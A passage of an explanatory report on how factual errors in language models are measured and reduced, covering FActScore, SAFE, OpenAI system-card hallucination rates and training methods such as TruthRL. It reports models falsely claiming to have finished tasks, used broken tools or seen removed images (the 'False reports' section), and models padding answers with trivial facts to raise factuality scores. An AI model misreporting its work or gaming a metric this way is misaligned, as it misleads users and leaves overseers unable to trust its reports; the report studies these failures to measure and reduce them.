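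The researchers called this "superhuman" performance. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, objected that it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". FActScore's annotators were freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour, and the researchers did not compare SAFE with professional fact-checkers. The annotators also worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, which may explain some of the disagreements. The result supports the claim that SAFE is a cheap substitute for hired annotators more strongly than the claim that it is more accurate than careful people.

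If the 100 disagreements were typical, SAFE was wrong on roughly 7% of all facts, because it disagreed with the annotators on 28% of them and was wrong in 24% of those cases. Any mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared would add to that. An error rate of 7% matters little when a model's score is 58%, but it matters a great deal when models make very few mistakes.

### OpenAI's 1% error rates

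By August 2025 models were making very few mistakes on these questions. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took the prompts from FActScore and LongFact but replaced the checkers with its reasoning model o3. In one call, o3 listed the relevant claims in an answer. In further calls, it checked the claims in groups of ten, searching the web up to three times for each claim and marking it true, false or unsure. The table shows the error rates OpenAI published for o3 itself and for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering.

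| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | o3, browsing on | o3, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| FActScore biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

There is little sign that using o3 as the checker biased the results in favor of its own answers. The gap between the two models is also wide enough that ordinary checking errors are unlikely to explain it.

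However, an error rate of 1.0% on these prompts is not the same as a FActScore of 99%. Min and colleagues counted a fact against the model if Wikipedia did not support it. OpenAI describes its measure as the fraction of factually incorrect claims, which suggests that "unsure" claims did not count as errors, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly. How these claims are counted can affect the error rate more than the choice of model does. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from models' answers against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. The error rate for those claims is 3% or 45%, depending on whether inconclusive claims count as errors.

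OpenAI also reported error rates instead of F1@K, so its results don't show whether the answers covered more or less than before. OpenAI instructs the checker to expect up to 100 claims in some answers. At a 1% error rate, an answer with 100 claims would contain one false claim on average.

Other developers adopted the same kind of measure. In *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI tested its model on 500 biography questions with web search. According to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate*, the error rate was 2.97%, down from 9.89% for the earlier model. xAI's chart uses the name "FActScore" for a rate where lower is better, although in 2023 a higher FActScore was better.

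### Reliable models or easy questions?

The improvement looks larger with o3 as the baseline than it would with some other models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) includes the older GPT-4.1 in a similar test without web search.

| Prompts | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| FActScore biographies | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

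GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4.1 on LongFact. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, had error rates of only 1.1% and 1.8% on the two sets of LongFact prompts. With so many models near 1%, LongFact is no longer useful for comparing good models, and a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily come from the checker. On biographies, GPT-5's error rate was less than half of GPT-4.1's, which is better evidence of progress.

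Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, attribute LongFact's low error rates to its topics, which are well documented on the web. In their own test of law, medicine, research and coding questions, even the best system with web search had an error rate of about 30%. The two rates come from different checkers and definitions of an error, but a gap that large is hard to explain without a difference in difficulty. The lesser-known people in FActScore are less well documented, which probably explains why turning browsing off raised error rates much more for biographies than for LongFact.

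Testing models on people who are not famous is also useful. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked roughly 30 models for his own biography and checked the answers himself. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, made no errors, while Grok 4 made at least nine. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond celebrities, but the test covers only one person and one prompt, and a researcher has a larger online presence than most people. GPT-4o mini made no errors and the larger GPT-4o made two, which also suggests that chance had a large part in the ranking. GPT-5 nano, which made no errors, gave the shortest answer, and gpt-oss-20b, which made the most, gave the longest.

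The 1% figures are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 rarely makes a checkable mistake about a well-documented subject, but not a good estimate of how often it is wrong about a rare disease or a local court case. OpenAI's separate error rates on prompts that resemble ChatGPT traffic are a better guide to ordinary use.

### Claims that lose their context

Some sentences are hard to split into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Each fragment would be easy to check, but checking them separately would miss the relationship the statement asserts between them. Splitting can also make a claim impossible to check, as when FActScore's splitter produced "His notable film credits include The Game" without identifying the man.

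SAFE's rewriting step fixes many unclear pronouns, but Song and colleagues found that SAFE splits answers too finely. From one description of Longwood House, it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that few such museums are better, and that this holds worldwide. If the last claim is true, so are the other three, and SAFE gives the answer four points for one piece of information.

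SAFE also extracted the claims "3.2 is a number" and, from a personal story, "My grandpa assembled a TV". Song and colleagues built a method that reads the neighbouring sentences and extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute. Three annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. The test was somewhat unfair to SAFE because, to save time and money, Song and colleagues left out its relevance step, which might have removed some of the worst claims. But they also found that this step sometimes discards claims worth checking.

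Another remedy is to give the checker both the short claim and a version with its context restored. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that this changes some verdicts. OpenAI's checker receives the whole answer with each group of claims and is instructed not to count a claim as an error if the evidence contradicts only the extracted wording and not the answer itself. This prevents some false alarms, but it helps less when each claim is true and the original sentence is still misleading.

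Splitting answers into claims may also matter less as checkers improve. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research in which splitting helped weak checkers more than strong ones.

### Raising the score with trivial facts

A model can raise its precision by adding any claim that is certain to be true. A biography of Joe Biden that consisted only of "Biden is a human" repeated ten times would get a perfect FActScore. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a developer could exploit this. They trained the small model Mistral-7B to write biographies full of either obvious or repeated facts, and scored them with FActScore and SAFE.

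Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before they reach the checker. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generic facts, such as that the subject is a person and is famous. It then selects the most informative set in which no claim implies another. It would keep only one of the four claims about Longwood House.

| Mistral-7B's biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
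|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model that contains very little information about most people, reached a FActScore of 82.2% after training on obvious facts. With CORE, its score was below 1%.

F1@K doesn't solve this problem, because each obvious or repeated claim also counts towards K. It could even encourage padding if a developer trains a model on the score. OpenAI instructs o3 to list a repeated claim only once, but doesn't instruct it to leave out obvious claims. There's no evidence that GPT-5 pads its answers this way, but a published error rate would be easier to interpret alongside the number of informative claims per answer.

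### True claims in a false biography

An answer can also be false when all its claims are true. Asked about Dick Hanley, Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, explain that FActScore gives this biography 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men.

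D-FActScore, an alternative to FActScore, first groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against only that page. One biography that combined three men named John Hemming scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people and gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Two open models, Llama and Tulu, scored 8% to 16% lower under D-FActScore than under FActScore. ChatGPT was much better at distinguishing people with the same name, so newer models may rarely mix them up. But FActScore would be unlikely to reveal the mistake if they did, because its test set was chosen to avoid ambiguous names, while users may ask about a doctor or a job applicant with a common name.

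### Evidence from search snippets

SAFE reads only the snippets that Google displays under each result, and Fan and colleagues point out that this can cause errors in both directions. A true claim may look unsupported because the evidence is in a table or footnote on the linked page, and a false one may pass because a snippet is ambiguous. Snippets are usually enough to check a date of birth, but much less often enough to check the details of a scientific method.

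Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims from answers to research questions. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The two agreed on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time. SAFE matched their joint verdict on 81.8% of claims, and a checker that could read full pages and PDFs matched it on 87.9%, or about seven more claims.

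## OpenAI's release documents: from a warning to an error rate

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, reporting the results of its safety tests. The way its release documents treat factual errors changed greatly in three and a half years. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 listed hallucination as a limitation, described GPT-4 as "not fully reliable" and advised users to take great care with its output in high-stakes uses. By October 2026, OpenAI was presenting factual accuracy as a selling point. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, the launch post for a mid-priced model, has a section headed "A significant step up on factuality and coding".

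The 2023 report did say that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal questions designed to provoke errors, which covered nine categories such as history, science and code. The accompanying system card separated "open-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about the world, from "closed-domain" ones, where a model adds to a text it was told to stick to. This is close to the distinction between factuality and faithfulness. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding the first kind and 29 points higher at avoiding the second. Both figures showed an improvement, but a score on trick questions doesn't measure how much of an ordinary answer is wrong.

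### PersonQA

The error rate on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, rose in April 2025 with two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The first two rows of the table come from the system card for those models. The other two can be calculated from them if both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all the questions.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
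| Wrong (OpenAI's "hallucination rate") | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| No answer | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |

The rate for o3 was twice that of o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, and so made more right and more wrong ones, but that the cause needed more research. The figures fit that explanation fairly well. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 that o1 skipped, and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. The questions that o1 skipped were probably harder than average, which would also help explain why o3 was wrong more often when it did answer. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

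The next month OpenAI opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the page lists hallucination rates among other results, and OpenAI planned to update it between launches.

### Errors in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI set out to measure how often GPT-5 made factual errors in ordinary use. It gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them search the web, as ChatGPT does by default. A judge model, also with web access, checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking with o3. The first three rows below are from OpenAI's chart of the results.

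| ChatGPT prompts, browsing on | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Wrong claims per answer (estimated) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is an estimate from the other figures. If 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were wrong, the average of 5.9 correct claims per answer was the remaining 90.4%. An average answer therefore had about 6.5 claims (5.9 ÷ 0.904), of which about 0.6 were wrong. The estimate is imprecise because OpenAI rounded its averages and may have calculated a rate for each answer before averaging, which would give long answers less weight than they have here.

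Both new models also made fewer correct claims. The tradeoff looks good for gpt-5-thinking, which made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per answer than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. It is less clear for gpt-5-main, which made 0.4 fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o but 0.9 fewer correct ones. Around a third of gpt-5-main's reduction in wrong claims came from making fewer claims altogether. Making fewer claims may be an improvement if GPT-4o's extra claims were padding, but these figures can't show whether they were, because they don't measure coverage.

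Readers can easily mistake a percentage of claims for a percentage of answers. New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* states that GPT-5 produces incorrect answers about 10% of the time, a figure that probably comes from gpt-5-main's error rate of 9.6% of claims. If those errors fell at random, nearly half of the model's answers would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in answers on difficult subjects, but it could still be well above 10%. In the same article, the OpenAI executive Nick Turley advises people to use ChatGPT as a second opinion, so OpenAI was still giving this warning after its error rate had become much better.

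### A judge that agreed with people 75% of the time

OpenAI checked its judge model by asking people to assess the same claims, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Google's researchers had reached much the same conclusion about SAFE.

The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. In a random sample of GPT-4o's claims, a judge that marked every claim correct would agree with a perfect human checker about 87% of the time. OpenAI may well have included a large share of claims that the judge had flagged, which would make agreement harder to reach and the result more informative. The human checkers also saw only the claims that the judge had extracted, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors in sentences the judge had missed.

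The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of correct claims (an invented figure), about two thirds of gpt-5-thinking's apparent errors would be false alarms, compared with about a fifth of o3's, and the real gap between the two models would be wider than the published one. If the judge missed errors, the published rates would all be too low. The judge's mistakes could account for the whole gap only if its error rate differed greatly between the two models' answers.

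### Different tests for different releases

OpenAI kept changing the test, so the 4.5% can't be reliably compared with figures from later releases. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card again used prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations and a judge with web access, and included new results for the GPT-5 thinking model. In these results, 1.1% of that model's claims were incorrect, down from 4.5%, but 7.3% of its answers contained a major error, up from 4.8%.

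An update to the model is unlikely to have removed three quarters of its errors while making serious ones more common. More likely, OpenAI changed the prompts, the judge or the way the judge counted claims. If the judge split answers into more and smaller claims, for example, the percentage of wrong claims could fall even if just as many answers contained a mistake. On the newer test, the rate fell by 27% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, whereas comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the 4.5% in the GPT-5 card would give a fall of more than 80%.

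The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.1, which came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, with 1.5% of claims incorrect and major errors in 8.8% of answers. GPT-5.2 cut incorrect claims by 47% compared with GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's headline figures for GPT-5.5 Instant were relative reductions. AI Tools Verified (2026) dates the announcement to 5 May 2026, when the model was the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on what it called high-stakes prompts, which *Public evidence library* lists as medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims.

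A reduction of 52.5% could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, and the difference would matter to someone asking about a drug dose. "Fewer claims" could also refer to a count instead of a rate. A model can lower the count by writing less, as gpt-5-main did, so the reduction is easier to interpret when answer length is also reported.

In August 2026 OpenAI changed the unit again, to answers with at least one factual error. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that such answers were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The article's summary gives this as "68% fewer factual errors", which is a different quantity. If every answer went from four errors to one, there would be 75% fewer errors but just as many answers with an error.

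OpenAI had also tuned the updated Sol to give shorter, more direct answers. Shorter answers have fewer chances to include an error, so length could account for some of the improvement. It is unlikely to account for all of it, since the answers would have to be less than a third as long as before.

These reductions can't be combined to measure progress across several releases. Compounding the 52.5% and 68% reductions would suggest that errors fell by 85% between GPT-5.3 Instant and the updated Sol, but the first figure is for claims on high-stakes prompts and the second is for answers. To measure that progress, OpenAI would need to run old and new models on the same set of prompts with the same judge, and keep those prompts out of training.

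### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, in September 2026. The hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often Astra's answers contained any error and how often they repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

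The largest gains came at very low reasoning settings, which should benefit ordinary users. In a document on its August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the lowest settings because they represent the vast majority of use.

OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations will be much higher than in normal use. People have found a mistake in every flagged conversation, or think they have, while most requests to ChatGPT are easier for models. For example, a model could be wrong in 40% of the flagged conversations but only 3% of all conversations.

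Selecting conversations this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 10% of conversations, with no tendency to fail on the same ones. If a tester keeps only the conversations where the first model failed, its error rate in that set is 100%, while the second model's is still 10%. The second model then seems to make 90% fewer errors, although it is no better.

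Real tests are less lopsided than this, because a question that is difficult for one model tends to be difficult for others, and a model may avoid its earlier mistake when asked the same question again. OpenAI also drew the conversations from users of its prior models in general, so the bias against Sol depends on how many of those conversations were Sol's own failures. The measure most open to this bias is whether a model repeats the reported error. A new model may avoid that error and make another, so OpenAI's other measure, whether the answer contains any error, is more useful.

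Users can only report mistakes they notice. Someone is more likely to spot a wrong date in the history of their own town than a false claim about how two unfamiliar drugs interact, so flagged conversations probably under-represent the errors that are hardest to notice. Some reports will also be mistaken.

A difficult test is especially useful for separating the best models, because it can do so with fairly few questions. This is harder with LongFact, where many models have error rates near 1%. However, the error rate on a test chosen to cause failures should not be taken as the rate in everyday use.

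It is easy to make that mistake with the figures for GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Terra as OpenAI's everyday model, meant for routine work such as filling in forms and drafting messages. The Peruvian news outlet Crónica Viva (2026), in *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra*, reports an error rate of 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra on an internal test, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, both at low reasoning effort.

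OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, again has a section on cases flagged by users. Error rates this high would fit a test of that kind, whereas it would be very surprising if GPT-5.6 Terra had been wrong more than half the time in daily use. The fall of nearly 37 percentage points is strong evidence that the new Terra handles such difficult prompts better, but its new error rate doesn't mean that one in six of its ordinary answers is wrong.

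### A rate that changed on launch day

Astra's best-known error rate came from its launch post, not its system card. Using archived copies of the post, Forlini (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the rate changed twice within about a day.

| Version of the launch post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
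| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, when *Fortune* published | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The lower figures appeared around the time the page became widely available. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m. and then withdrawn it. The company said that it could not disclose why, but that the reasons had nothing to do with the benchmarks. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models performed.

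If a few points of variation are normal, neither of Astra's rates, 4.2% or 2%, is very precise. The 8-point gap between Astra and Sol is harder to attribute to such variation, and Sol had the higher rate in every version. Both models' rates also fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which suggests a change in how OpenAI ran or scored the test more than chance variation in Astra's result. Because Astra's rate was already lower, these similar drops increased its relative advantage from 66% fewer errors than Sol to 79% fewer.

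Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told *Fortune* that companies can rerun tests quickly and that better numbers help their marketing. They also complained that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation", including the number of test items. That number would help show whether chance could explain the revised rate. With 200 items, a 4.2% rate has a sampling error of almost 3 points either way, so a change to 2% could be chance. With 5,000 items, the margin is about half a point, and the change would need another explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who works on benchmarks, was less surprised, because test settings often change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what they had changed whenever they revised a score.

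The 4.2% may well measure how often Astra misdescribes its own capabilities, rather than how often it gets facts about the world wrong. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, lists the figure in its table of alignment results as an "internal hallucination benchmark". The post's text describes a "capability-hallucination" test, which checks whether a model makes misleading claims about what it can do, and says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its capabilities. The benchmark and the test may be the same, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%.

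### False reports of a model's own work

Suppose a user attaches a photograph of the Calder Street pool and asks how many lanes it has, but the upload fails. If the model answers "six", it has made an unsupported claim about a picture it never received, even though the pool does have six lanes. A model also makes an unsupported claim when it says it ran a program's tests or searched the web but did not. Such claims can be checked against the record of what the model received and did.

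OpenAI found that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't, or invented earlier experiences. OpenAI calls this deception, although its tests can show only that a report didn't match what happened, not that the model meant to mislead. In three tests for the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI made the task impossible or removed something the model needed, then measured the share of responses that a classifier marked as deceptive.

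| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing tool that did not work | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a chart, with the image removed | 87% | 9% |

The missing charts came from CharXiv, a set of questions about figures in scientific papers. Without the images, o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time. The obstacles in the coding tests included a missing network connection and tasks too large for the model to finish. OpenAI tried 11 types of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of them.

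OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks of the same three kinds and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The large falls therefore show that the training worked on situations like those it covered. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, comes from outside OpenAI and contains a wider range of questions that have no proper answer, including some with false premises. The share of these questions that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. Learning to mention a missing image seems to have carried over only partly to noticing a flawed question.

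OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also come after this training. The coding test counted false statements in the final response about what the model had done or checked, which tools it could use, or what work was still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. In the other test, the model had a task that would normally need a web search but had no working search tool. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

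A model fails the search test if it doesn't mention that the search tool is broken, even if it answers from memory and every claim it makes is true. This rule is sensible because a user who assumes the answer comes from a fresh search may rely on it too much, particularly for news or prices.

OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke false reports, so the rates from these tasks are no more typical of daily use than the rates from flagged conversations. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its own products. The results are more directly relevant to companies that build their own software on Astra, because they may not include such instructions.

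### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also separates errors about the world from errors about the model's input. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes separate tests for "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations". The second category presumably includes cases like the missing chart. Anthropic also tested whether the model would accept a false premise or give in to pressure from a user. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic has since released newer models.

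Google has relied more on public benchmarks. Its launch results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 included a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Other researchers can run that test, unlike OpenAI's tests on private conversations. But short questions with one correct answer poorly represent what people ask a chatbot, and the score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

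## Reducing unsupported claims by training and by decoding

OpenAI's release documents show how error rates changed between models but give little detail about the training behind the changes. Other researchers have published their methods in full, mostly for small open models. Some retrain a model with a reward for accurate answers, while others leave the model as it is and change decoding, the process by which software picks each word of the output.

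### Why precision alone is a poor reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This kind of training drove the recent progress of reasoning models using mathematics and programming problems, where a program can often check an answer exactly, but no program can check a biography that way.

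Training of this kind may even have made models less reliable about facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using six sets of questions that call for long answers. The reasoning models had lower precision, with 45% for DeepSeek-R1 against 55% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38% for QwQ-32B against 51% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that developers had concentrated on mathematics and code and overlooked factual accuracy.

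If precision is the reward, a model can raise its score by writing less or by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could score well by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

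### Combining precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore added two terms to the reward:

> reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original, untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

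The first term is close to precision. The researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers: an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5, while an answer with fifty scores 0.98. Because of the logarithm in the second term, each extra supported claim adds less than the one before.

The researchers counted claims with VeriScore, a method by Song and colleagues that extracts only claims a search can check. The original version took about two minutes per answer. Training produced almost 16,000 answers, so checking them one after another would have taken three weeks. The researchers rewrote VeriScore to extract claims from all sentences at once, run the Google searches at the same time, and then verify all the claims together. This cut the time to under five seconds per answer, but it took eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model,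 running on 32 high-end graphics processors, to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers first fine-tuned that model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its own most accurate answers. They then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is more accurate than the other. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

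| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Fine-tuned | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning and reached almost the same precision, but reinforcement learning kept the answers useful. Reinforcement learning also halved the number of unsupported claims per answer, from 22.1 to 10.8, while supported claims increased, so the model didn't gain precision by writing less. On biographies, however, precision rose from 26% to only 47%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported.

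The researchers also trained versions with different parts of the reward.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

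The version with the highest precision scored lowest in GPT-4o's preference judgments because it padded its answers with true but general statements. Without the preference column, it would have looked like the best model. Rewarding precision alone did not shorten answers here, perhaps because of the added 1 in the formula. The researchers' main model has λ set to zero, so its answers became more detailed without any direct reward for detail.

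The relevance term may not fully solve the padding problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study that reran several published methods, examined a reward of this type and found that the relevance term contributed little. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. About two fifths of the long responses contained filler, whichever method produced them.

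### TruthRL: a separate score for declining

A short question with a known answer is easier to score, and the main choice is what to give a model that declines. Many training schemes give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a model's attempts at a hard question are all either wrong or "I don't know", they all score −1, and the model learns nothing from the difference between them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used three values:

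> reward = +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining, −1 for a wrong answer

Because training compares each answer's reward with its group's average, the effect of a refusal depends on the other answers in the group. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, a group of two wrong answers and two refusals averages −0.5, so the refusals are above average. A group of three correct answers and one refusal averages 0.75, so the refusal is below average. The same reward therefore discourages refusals on questions that the model can usually answer.

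The reward for declining also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. A guess with probability p of being right has an average reward of 2p − 1, so if declining has a reward of 0, guessing is better only when p is above 50%. Wei and colleagues tried four rewards for declining with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages. The second column below follows from the formula, and some of the percentages follow from the others, since the three outcomes add up to 100%.

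| Reward for declining | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers and gave more correct ones than the untrained model. Compared with training that used a reward of −1 for declining to answer, its share of correct answers was 3.7 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 20 points lower, a tradeoff most users would probably accept.

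Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining to answer, but their main score, the share correct minus the share wrong, also counts declining as 0. If the score gave half a point for declining, the model trained with +0.5 would score slightly higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

The method worked less well without retrieval, when the model had no documents to consult. Across four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. The only test outside factual questions was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the Llama model's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. The method apparently didn't harm that model's arithmetic, but no test covered its writing or coding.

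### All or nothing: the binary reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, went back to two values but applied them to long answers as well as short ones:

> reward = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, otherwise 0

The checker reads the whole answer alongside eight retrieved passages instead of splitting it into claims. This and fetching the web pages in advance made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

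The rule doesn't penalize claims that the passages don't mention, but a single claim that contradicts them removes the whole reward. Longer answers have more chances to include a contradiction, so the safest answer is very short, and "I don't know" always gets full credit.

A penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities keeps the model from always declining to answer. The other two methods also use this penalty, but the binary reward depends on it more. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers and its general quality fell.

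With a suitable penalty, the model mainly left out claims it had been getting wrong. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The next table compares the binary reward with a VeriScore reward for the same model, Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to general requests.

| | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
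|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten ability tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

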